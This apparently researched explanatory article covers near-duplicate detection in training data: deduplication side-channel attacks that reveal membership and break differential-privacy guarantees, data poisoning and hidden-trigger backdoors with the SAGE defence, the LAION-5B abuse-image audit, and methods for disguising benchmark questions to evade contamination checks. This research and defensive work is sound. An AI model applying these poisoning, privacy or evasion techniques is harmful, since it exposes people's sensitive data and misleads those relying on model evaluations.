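To see how common fuzzy duplicates are, the researchers chose 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama. They searched 5% of the collection for altered versions and scaled up the results. Each passage had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Their measurements suggest that each version within 14 edits has the effect of 0.6 to 1 exact copy. If these effects add up, the 4,000 versions are equivalent to 2,400 to 4,000 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actual exact copies.

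Some developers also delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. This would still leave about 2,500 versions of each passage within 20 edits, and 6,000 within 30, because scattered differences break up the identical runs. The researchers chose these passages because they were heavily repeated, and most text has far fewer near-copies. But SlimPajama contains over 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times.

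Deleting shorter runs would catch more near-copies but also break up documents and remove useful text. In the French example, it could delete the facts about individual communes along with the template. Ntumba (2026) describes a more worrying case in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*. Colleagues ask a chatbot to rewrite an email, some slides and some talking points about the same confidential project. If the chatbot's developer trains on those conversations, a filter for exact repeats would keep all three, and the model might reconstruct the confidential information from them.

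A developer might instead compare texts by meaning, but Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording mattered much more. Paraphrases by three AI models counted as only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original wording counted for more. But Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact copies once models become capable enough. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, so both results may be right.

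### Similar to one image but not to each other

Two items can each be a near-copy of a third without being near-copies of each other. Picture the target's embedding as an arrow of length 1. An embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target extends 0.9 along that arrow and √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, sideways. For two such embeddings whose sideways parts are at an angle φ to each other, the similarity is

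0.9² + (1 − 0.9²) cos φ = 0.81 + 0.19 cos φ

If the sideways parts are at right angles, cos φ is 0 and the similarity is 0.81. Both items match the target at a threshold of 0.9, but they do not match each other. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so hundreds of items can match the target without matching one another.

Any filter that groups matching pairs can put dissimilar images in the same group. In MONET, two images that each have a similarity of 0.75 to a third are grouped together, even though their similarity to each other could be as low as 0.125. The developers then keep only one of the three. Without the third image, both of the others could have stayed in the collection.

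The presence of one item can therefore determine whether others are kept. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this to reveal whether a particular image was in the training data. That information can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model on scans of cancer patients, learning that somebody's scan was among them would reveal the diagnosis.

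The attacker must already have the target image and be able to add items to the training data and query the finished model. The attacker plants near-copies that match the target but not each other. If the target is in the data, the filter treats the planted copies as one group and removes all or nearly all of them. Otherwise most of them stay. The attacker then queries the model to find out whether it learned the copies.

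Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained each model on a random half of the collection, chose 250 target images, and planted up to eight copies of each. They filtered the data with a popular free program at its usual threshold of 0.9. The table shows how many of the targets present in the data were correctly identified by the attack when it wrongly identified one in 10,000 absent targets as present.

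| Filter | Planted copies per target | Targets identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6.3% |
| Removes every item that has a copy | 1 | 98.0% |
| Removes exact copies but keeps one | 1 | 40.9% |
| Removes near-copies but keeps one | 8 | 90.4% |

The rate without a filter comes from an earlier attack that also planted items. The attack is weakest when the filter keeps one of two exact copies, because the planted copy then has an even chance of being kept even if the target is present. With eight near-copies, only one remains if the target is present, which is much easier to detect.

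Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection because the version of the attack that uses a single exact copy does not depend on it. An attacker may also be able to plant items on a large scale. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in this web collection.

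The attack would probably be harder against a large image generator. The test models were small and were trained on the same data 100 times, so they had many chances to memorise the planted images. Debenedetti and colleagues also extended the idea to text, where an attacker who knows the rest of a medical form might work out the condition listed on it.

### A privacy guarantee that ignored the filter

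Some developers use differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee limits how much one item can change the chance of any result:

P(result with the item) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it) + δ

In this test, δ is a very small allowance of 0.00001. If ε is 1, including the item can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so the model reveals little about whether the item was in the data.

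Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one CIFAR-10 image, ran the same filter, and then trained models with differential privacy. They estimated the smallest ε consistent with what their attack revealed.

| Promised ε | Largest change in likelihood | Measured ε, at least | Corresponding change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 7.5 | 1,800 times |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 17 | 24 million times |
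| 3 | 20 times | 22 | 3.6 billion times |

The researchers trained 128 models, too few to observe a ratio of millions directly, so the larger values must depend on statistical assumptions. Even a much smaller value would violate a guarantee of 1.

The training method's privacy guarantee was mathematically correct, but it applied only to the data that remained after filtering. Adding or removing one image before the filter could change 256 images after it. For a change that large, a method with an ε of 1 guarantees only an ε of 256, which is effectively no protection. A valid guarantee requires analysing the filter and the training together.

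Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. If a person's record appears ten times, the privacy limit grows from *e* (about 2.7) to *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000), even without an attacker. Ordinary duplicates are also far more common than planted images, so the recommendation makes sense for most developers. It is less convincing for a hospital that accepts data from outsiders and promises patients a specific level of privacy.

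### Using similarity to remove planted images

Developers can also use similarity to find planted images. In data poisoning, an attacker adds subtly altered pictures to the training data so that the trained model misclassifies an image the attacker has chosen. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, compares every training image with a few examples that an expert has labeled as clean or poisoned.

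In tests on CIFAR-10, the attackers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images, and SAGE had only 20 clean and two poisoned examples. It found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Without a defence, the two stronger attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. SAGE also removed about 270 to 510 of the clean images (0.6% to 1%), so up to half of what it removed was harmless.

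SAGE performed worse on other tests. On a larger collection with 200 categories, it found only half of the poisoned images, though this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four attacks that make a model respond to a hidden visual pattern, SAGE lowered success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

SAGE relies on poisoned images resembling one another. Han and colleagues recognise that an attacker could make the images more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, but they did not test this. They also assume that the expert's judgements are correct, although they cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images.

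Such a defence can itself leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues studied one for shared training that gives less weight to participants whose contributions resemble each other. By joining the training themselves, they could tell with 85% accuracy whether a particular person had taken part.

### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than 5.8 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, had developed its own filters to remove illegal content before release. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), an audit for the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed that the filters had missed some of this content.

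Thiel's team started with the entries that seemed most likely to be abuse images and sent their links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, so the team never had to download the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, checked the matches. The team used embeddings and a classifier to choose further candidates, and compared the cryptographic hashes in the list with those of known abuse images.

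404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that researchers found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The other two-thirds had no outside confirmation, but this does not mean that PhotoDNA was wrong about them. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said false matches were possible but unlikely.

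The audit examined about 32 million entries, roughly 0.5% of the list, and probably produced "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). About 30% of the links no longer worked. If the dead links had led to abuse images as often as the working ones, the true number among the examined entries would be about 43% higher. Thiel guessed that the whole problem could be two to five times as large as what he found.

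The audit showed that image generators had trained on real abuse images. Fortune (2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers had previously thought some models could produce abuse images mainly by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and innocent photographs of children.

### Could hash matching have kept the images out?

Hash matching would surely have removed most of the known abuse images from LAION's data, since PhotoDNA found many in the audit. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" if it had worked with a child-protection organisation from the start. That is too optimistic, because PhotoDNA missed about 1% of ordinary copies in Steinebach's tests and can miss a far larger share of disguised ones.

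A developer compiling training data can also tolerate far more false matches than a platform can. At the looser of the two PhotoDNA thresholds that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested, about one face photograph in 600 would falsely match a list of a million codes. Even if every picture in LAION-5B were a portrait, dropping all the matches would remove less than 0.2% of the collection. By comparison, MONET's safety filters removed about 2%. The developer can discard matching pictures without anyone looking at them, although somebody should check a picture before reporting the website that hosts it.

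A loose threshold would help mainly with ordinary copies, since Jain and colleagues evaded PDQ at even the loosest threshold they tried.

### The cleaned list and later collections

LAION withdrew the list in December 2023. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, which it had checked against lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the audit, but could not guarantee that it had found every link to abuse images, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*.

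Cleaning a public list of links is difficult because a record of the removed links could lead people to the abuse images. Thiel therefore recommended removing much more than the known links, such as all explicit material or all images of children.

Cleaning the list also doesn't change models that have already trained on the old one. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easily available until the week of the cleaned list's release, when Runway withdrew it. For new models, removing all images of children from the training data gives only limited protection, according to CISPA's 2026 study *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

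The child-safety organisation Thorn reports in material from 2025 that abuse images turned up in the public collection NudeNet as well as in LAION-5B. It gives no separate number for NudeNet.

MONET's developers kept images from LAION only if they also appeared in a version of Re-LAION without explicit material, which removed 1.29 million images. They then ran three explicit-content classifiers over the whole collection and removed every image that at least one of them flagged, another 1.19 million in total. In describing these filters, they do not mention comparing images directly with a child-protection organisation's hashes.

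This matters because about 44 million of MONET's images are real pictures from sources other than LAION, such as COYO and Flickr, which Re-LAION's checks do not cover. The classifiers are the main protection against abuse images in this group. Aubin and colleagues set them strictly and accepted false matches, including nudes in paintings and sculptures, but do not estimate how many illegal images the classifiers would miss. They also inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few explicit images and found nothing harmful, which is encouraging, but 100 images is a very small sample of 118.6 million.

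### Failures that nobody has tested in public

None of the work on training data measures how often deliberately disguised abuse images get past a developer's filters. The audit of LAION-5B shows only that known images got through LAION's own filter, and there is no sign that anyone had disguised them to get past it. No one has published a test of whether forged SSCD matches could make a pipeline like MONET's discard pictures an attacker chose, although Kazempourradi and colleagues easily forged such matches in an image registry.

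Outsiders know even less about commercial models. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but he could audit Stable Diffusion's data only because LAION had published its list. Companies that keep their training data secret could publish the hash lists and thresholds they used, the number of matches, and the share of matches that were false.

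## Finding test questions in training data

Companies that keep their training data secret still publish their models' scores on public benchmarks. Readers of those scores need to know whether the models had already seen the questions. Developers look for leaked questions with much the same tools they use to remove duplicates. These tools find exact copies easily but often miss reworded questions, and looser settings flag many questions that were not leaked.

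### Why a leak inflates a score

A benchmark score should show how often a model solves questions it has not seen. Suppose a model solves a share *p* of new questions, a share *c* of the test has leaked, and the model gets a share *q* of the leaked questions right. Its score is then

(1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*

If a fifth of the test questions have leaked into the training data, a model that solves 50% of new questions and 95% of leaked ones scores 59% instead of 50%.

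Dropping the leaked questions and scoring the model on the rest works only if evaluators find every leak and if training on the leaked questions did not help with the others. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy*, trained five small models on half of the questions in four benchmarks. After training on five copies of each question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 93% on that half, up from 55%. Its score on the other half also rose, from 54% to 63%, so even the questions it had not trained on gave an inflated result.

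Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimated how much leaked test questions had raised existing models' scores. They compared each model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the questions that had no match in the training data. For the largest Llama 1 model, the difference was about 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. These estimates could be too high, because leaked questions may be easier than the others and the researchers chose the matching thresholds that gave the clearest effect. They could also be too low if the leaked questions raised scores on the unmatched ones.

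### One question and four checks

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question:

> A bakery packs 12 rolls in each box. It fills 9 boxes in the morning and 6 boxes in the afternoon. How many rolls does it pack that day?

The answer is 12 × (9 + 6), or 180. The training data contain a rephrasing:

> Every carton at a bakery holds a dozen bread rolls. Staff fill nine cartons before noon and six after lunch. How many rolls do they pack that day?

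They also contain a different question on the same subject:

> A bakery bakes 200 rolls and sells 3 boxes of 24. How many rolls does it have left?

Its answer is 200 − 3 × 24, or 128. This is an ordinary exercise that a developer would want to keep.

**Exact match** compares the complete texts. It finds neither training question, which is right for the second but wrong for the rephrasing.

**Word overlap** looks for a run of consecutive words, called an n-gram, that appears in both texts. Developers often require a run of 8 to 13 words. The longest run that the benchmark question shares with its rephrasing is two words, "a bakery", but it shares a run of five words, "how many rolls does it", with the different question. Any minimum length short enough to flag the rephrasing would also flag the different question.

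**Embedding similarity** can detect the same meaning in different words, but a shared topic also raises it. Suppose the rephrasing has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the benchmark question and the different question has 0.83. These values are invented, and real ones depend on the embedding model. A threshold of 0.90 would miss both, while 0.80 would flag both. A threshold of 0.82 would be worse than either because it would flag only the different question.

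**A language model as judge** can compare two questions and decide whether they ask for the same thing. It should match the benchmark question with its rephrasing, which needs the same calculation, and reject the other question, which does not. But comparing 1,000 benchmark questions with 10 million training items would take 10 billion judgements, so developers first use embeddings to pick the nearest training items for each question. With ten items per question, the model has to judge only 10,000 pairs. It can reject items that are not rephrasings, but it cannot catch a rephrasing that the embedding search missed.

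### The first clear demonstration

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much these differences matter by training small models on rephrased test questions and then giving them the original tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | After training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
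| GSM8K, school arithmetic | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, programming | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

The small models matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which scored 67% on HumanEval. This was an extreme test, because the researchers rephrased the whole benchmark and, for MMLU, trained on it 16 times. A few rephrased questions scattered through a large training set would have a much smaller effect.

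They then tested the checks on sets of 200 pairs of questions, half of them a question with its rephrasing and half random. They reported an F1 score, which combines missed rephrasings and false matches:

F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed rephrasings)

Scores range from 0 for a check that finds nothing to 1 for a perfect check. The ranges in the table cover the MMLU subjects of algebra, sociology and US history.

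| Check | MMLU, rephrased in English | MMLU, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, rephrased in Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding, standard model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Embedding, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 | – | – |
| Language model judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

The judge made no false matches on MMLU, so its scores imply that it missed about 2 to 11 of every 100 rephrasings. The multilingual embedding's lowest score, on US history, implies that it found only about 6 in 100. This is odd because it found nearly all the Chinese translations of the same questions.

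The zeros for word overlap are less informative than they look, because Yang and colleagues had selected rephrasings that such a check would miss. The test was also easy for the other checks, because random pairs of questions are seldom as alike as the bakery questions, whereas a search through millions of training items finds those most easily mistaken for rephrasings of a test question.

The researchers showed that no single similarity threshold suited every subject. At 0.4, many different algebra questions matched one another. A threshold of 0.8 solved that problem but made rephrased sociology questions hard to find.

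Rephrased questions also turned up in real training data. In a small part of The Stack, a public collection of code, the judge found versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. It found versions of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model. A developer who trains on another model's output can therefore end up training on test questions without copying anything from the benchmark.

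### A similarity window of 0.75 to 0.95

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), from the technology company Cisco, shows how many innocent questions an embedding search can flag. The developers of this cybersecurity model searched public training collections for benchmark questions and kept candidates with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. The lower limit was meant to exclude unrelated text, and the upper limit to exclude near-identical copies, which they expected exact matching to find. A language model then judged some of the candidates.

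The table gives the share of benchmark questions for which each check found at least one match.

| Benchmark and training collection | Exact match | Eight-word overlap | Embedding | Embedding and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in Tülu 3 | 0% | 0.15% | 83% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K in OpenOrca | 0% | 0.08% | 91% | 0.8% |
| HumanEval in Tülu 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| MATH in Open-Platypus | 98% | 43% | 99.8% | 91% |

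Open-Platypus openly includes questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, so the high figures in the last row are correct. In the first row, an evaluator who relied on the embedding alone would discard 83% of GSM8K, although the judge confirmed matches for only 4.4%. The true share of matches may be somewhat higher, because the judge checked only a subset of the candidates.

One false match paired a benchmark question about the security risk of comparing text using "==" with an explanation of two similar JavaScript operators. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that an embedding model tends to score security texts as similar because they share so much vocabulary, so they raised the lower limit for similarity to 0.8 to reduce such errors.

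The upper limit probably also made the embedding check miss the closest copies in another collection, which was known to contain questions from a security benchmark. Exact matching found 33% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions in the collection, while the embedding check found only 13%. The window is therefore safe only in combination with checks that catch everything above it.

In a small 2024 pilot, Singh and colleagues used an embedding search that missed too many of the items it should have found. They give no miss rate and say the method needs more study. They had compressed the embeddings to make a large collection searchable, which made the search approximate and may have caused some of the misses. Yang and colleagues got better results partly because they compared prepared pairs and did not have to find the right item in a large collection first.

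### Providers who hide contamination

Everything so far assumes that developers want to find leaked questions, but Dekoninck and colleagues also considered developers who profit from a high score. They distinguished four kinds of provider: those who actively clean their data, those who are honest but careless, those who openly train on test questions, and those who train on them and hide it. In 2024, they judged from published descriptions that most providers were probably honest but careless.

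Outsiders seldom have the training data, so many checks look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence in the exact wording of a question. One study tested seven such checks on individual questions, allowing each to wrongly flag 5% of the unleaked ones. The best check caught about 40% of the leaked questions when the model had trained on five unaltered copies of each. When the model had trained on rephrased versions, no check caught more than 7.5%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. Two methods for judging a whole benchmark at once also failed to detect training on rephrased questions.

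Checks on the training data did better, but they still missed many of the more heavily disguised questions. A language model judge detected over 97% of ordinary rephrasings, but between 12% and 50% of the heavily disguised questions, depending on the benchmark. Word overlap detected less than 1% of the heavily disguised questions.

Disguising the test questions also reduced the benefit of cheating. Training on five undisguised copies of each question raised scores on those questions by an average of 36 points, compared with 13 points for ordinary rephrasings. The heaviest disguise still raised scores by up to 13 points, which could easily change a model's place in a ranking. A dishonest provider would be checking its own data, so a better check would not expose it unless somebody independent could inspect the data.

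The image attacks on SSCD and NeuralHash used the matching function's own numbers to steer each change. Yang, Dekoninck and their colleagues instead had a language model reword questions, and some rewordings happened to have embeddings far from the original's. Neither team searched for wording that would push a question's embedding similarity below a threshold, or make an unrelated text match a test question, so their results don't show how well embedding checks would withstand an attack optimised against the embedding. Such an attack would be harder on text than on images.

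### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded questions that had entered training data without apparent intent to cheat. They studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the text from its main training phase and all the data from later phases, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark question, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of items and had a language model judge them.

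They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. By this definition, they found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

Similarity helped find duplicates but could not reliably identify them on its own. Between 60% and 85% of candidates with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so a filter with that threshold would also delete many legitimate items. Only 28% of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their single nearest match, but 76% had one among the nearest 100 in each collection. Yang and colleagues had judged only the nearest match in some collections, so they probably missed many rephrasings there.

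Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that people had labelled as different. With 100 candidates per question, even an error rate of 1% would give 63% of questions at least one false duplicate, if the errors were independent:

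1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The researchers rechecked the matches with a second, stronger model, which should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP result is fairly secure because about 40% of its sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain. The Codeforces figure is less certain.

The team then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the half used for training and the other half. Rewritten MBPP exercises raised scores by about 9 points on the half used for training and 7 on the other. On ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, rewritten versions barely helped, and one set of rewrites lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

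In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 rewritten MuSR questions, four for each of 125 originals, into 10,000 training examples. They based this rate on MBPP. If 40% of the 0.1% of items most similar to a test question are duplicates, that question has about four duplicates per 10,000 items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained without the rewritten questions.

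That estimate relies on the amount of duplication found for a different benchmark, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. For Olmo, part of the difference also arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57% to 51% in the second half of training. The experiment shows that reworded questions can raise scores substantially, but it does not measure how much they have raised the published scores of commercial models.

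### What developers do now

Published cleaning methods would have removed few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several of them from their developers' descriptions and ran them on the pairs they had found:

| Method | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13-word overlap | 6.1% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4, 50-character overlap | 6.5% | 0.27% |
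| Olmo 3, full method | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full method | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.57% |

Some developers still rely on word overlap alone. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models released in November, the developers searched all their training data for any run of eight words from 208 benchmarks. They removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. No collection in the data had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents, but the developers acknowledge that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

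Programming tests are especially likely to leak into training data when they draw on public code. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage for software engineering in which 41% of the data came from problem reports on GitHub and the code changes that resolved them. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, is built from the same kind of material. NVIDIA removed contamination by SWE-bench and by Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from every data source in that stage.

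A text search cannot detect when a benchmark has influenced the training data through the developers' decisions. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which presents a model for industrial purchasing, removed exact copies of its benchmark's questions and filtered for overlapping words. But it also used the model's mistakes on that benchmark to decide how to improve the training data. The paper therefore describes the benchmark as a development tool and not a blind test, which is more informative than reporting only that the filter found few matches.

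### When does a similar question count as contamination?

Researchers disagree about what these checks should look for. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) defines contamination broadly to include any similar information that is enough to point the model to the right answer. Discussions of a question, fragments of its solution and synthetic data could all count.

Singh and colleagues object that a model can answer factual questions only if the facts appear somewhere in its training data. They would count a verbatim copy of a test question as contamination, but usually not a passage that states the same fact in similar words. In one match that Yang and colleagues found, an MMLU question asks which meat goes into a Reuben sandwich, and a training item asks the same thing after a description of the sandwich that mentions corned beef. The training item looks like a leak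 because it repeats the question, but the description alone would be ordinary knowledge.

Arithmetic problems raise a different difficulty, because a model can reuse a remembered method even when the numbers change. If the bakery packs 10 rolls in each box and fills 7 boxes in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, the answer is now 120, so remembering 180 doesn't help, but the same method still works. Yang and colleagues found a similar pair in GSM8K, where a training question and a test question were nearly identical except for the names and numbers. They worried that a model might memorise the pattern without learning to solve other problems, but left open whether such pairs count as contamination.

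Spiesberger and colleagues' definition would include the altered bakery question, and even a more general problem whose solution covers the test question. For MBPP, it includes exercises such as calculating the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers from a list. Almost anyone learning to program does exercises like these. Finding duplicates of every MBPP question may therefore reflect how common the exercises are as much as it reflects a leak.

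Whether such training makes a score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to show. Training on similar functions is legitimate if a company claims that its model can write short Python functions, but it undermines the score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that users may not care about this distinction if developers can train models on every common task, but they argue that developers should then say openly that the tests no longer measure performance on new kinds of problem.

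They suggest also giving the model a second test of the same skill. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised Olmo's score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which looks like real improvement in programming, at least on short exercises. The MuSR gains did not carry over to a second set of mystery stories. But Olmo scored close to chance on that set both before and after training, so a real improvement might not have shown up there.

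Training on items that were similar to test questions but not duplicates did not clearly improve scores on any of the three benchmarks. Deleting everything above a loose similarity threshold would therefore remove useful data without making the scores much more accurate.

### Newly written and private tests

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by writing new questions. Scale AI wrote GSM1K, an arithmetic test that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, reports that some leading models did about equally well on both tests, while several Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1K. Those leading models evidently did not get their GSM8K scores mainly by remembering answers.

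Small differences between an old test and a new one can arise by chance. If a model's true accuracy is *p* on both tests and each has *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model's accuracy is about 80% on two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points with 1,000 questions in each set and 5.7 points with 100. With 100 questions per set, even a ten-point drop from one set to the other could be due to chance.

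A new question can also resemble old training data. Somebody could write the bakery question tomorrow without copying anything, and a model might already have been trained on the same calculation hundreds of times. Using new questions rules out memorised answers to the test itself but does not settle the wider dispute about similarity.

New test questions stay new only until somebody publishes them, so Yang and colleagues recommend one-time exams, such as weekly programming contests. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that good questions take time to write, that scores on different versions of a test are hard to compare, and that later models may train on earlier versions. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest keeping some questions the same in every version so that scores can be compared. Those questions would need the most protection, since a leak would distort every later comparison.

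Private tests keep the questions away from developers, but somebody else must then run them. If a model is available only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, where the developer could record them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Evaluators could publish each set for inspection after retiring it, when a leak would no longer matter.
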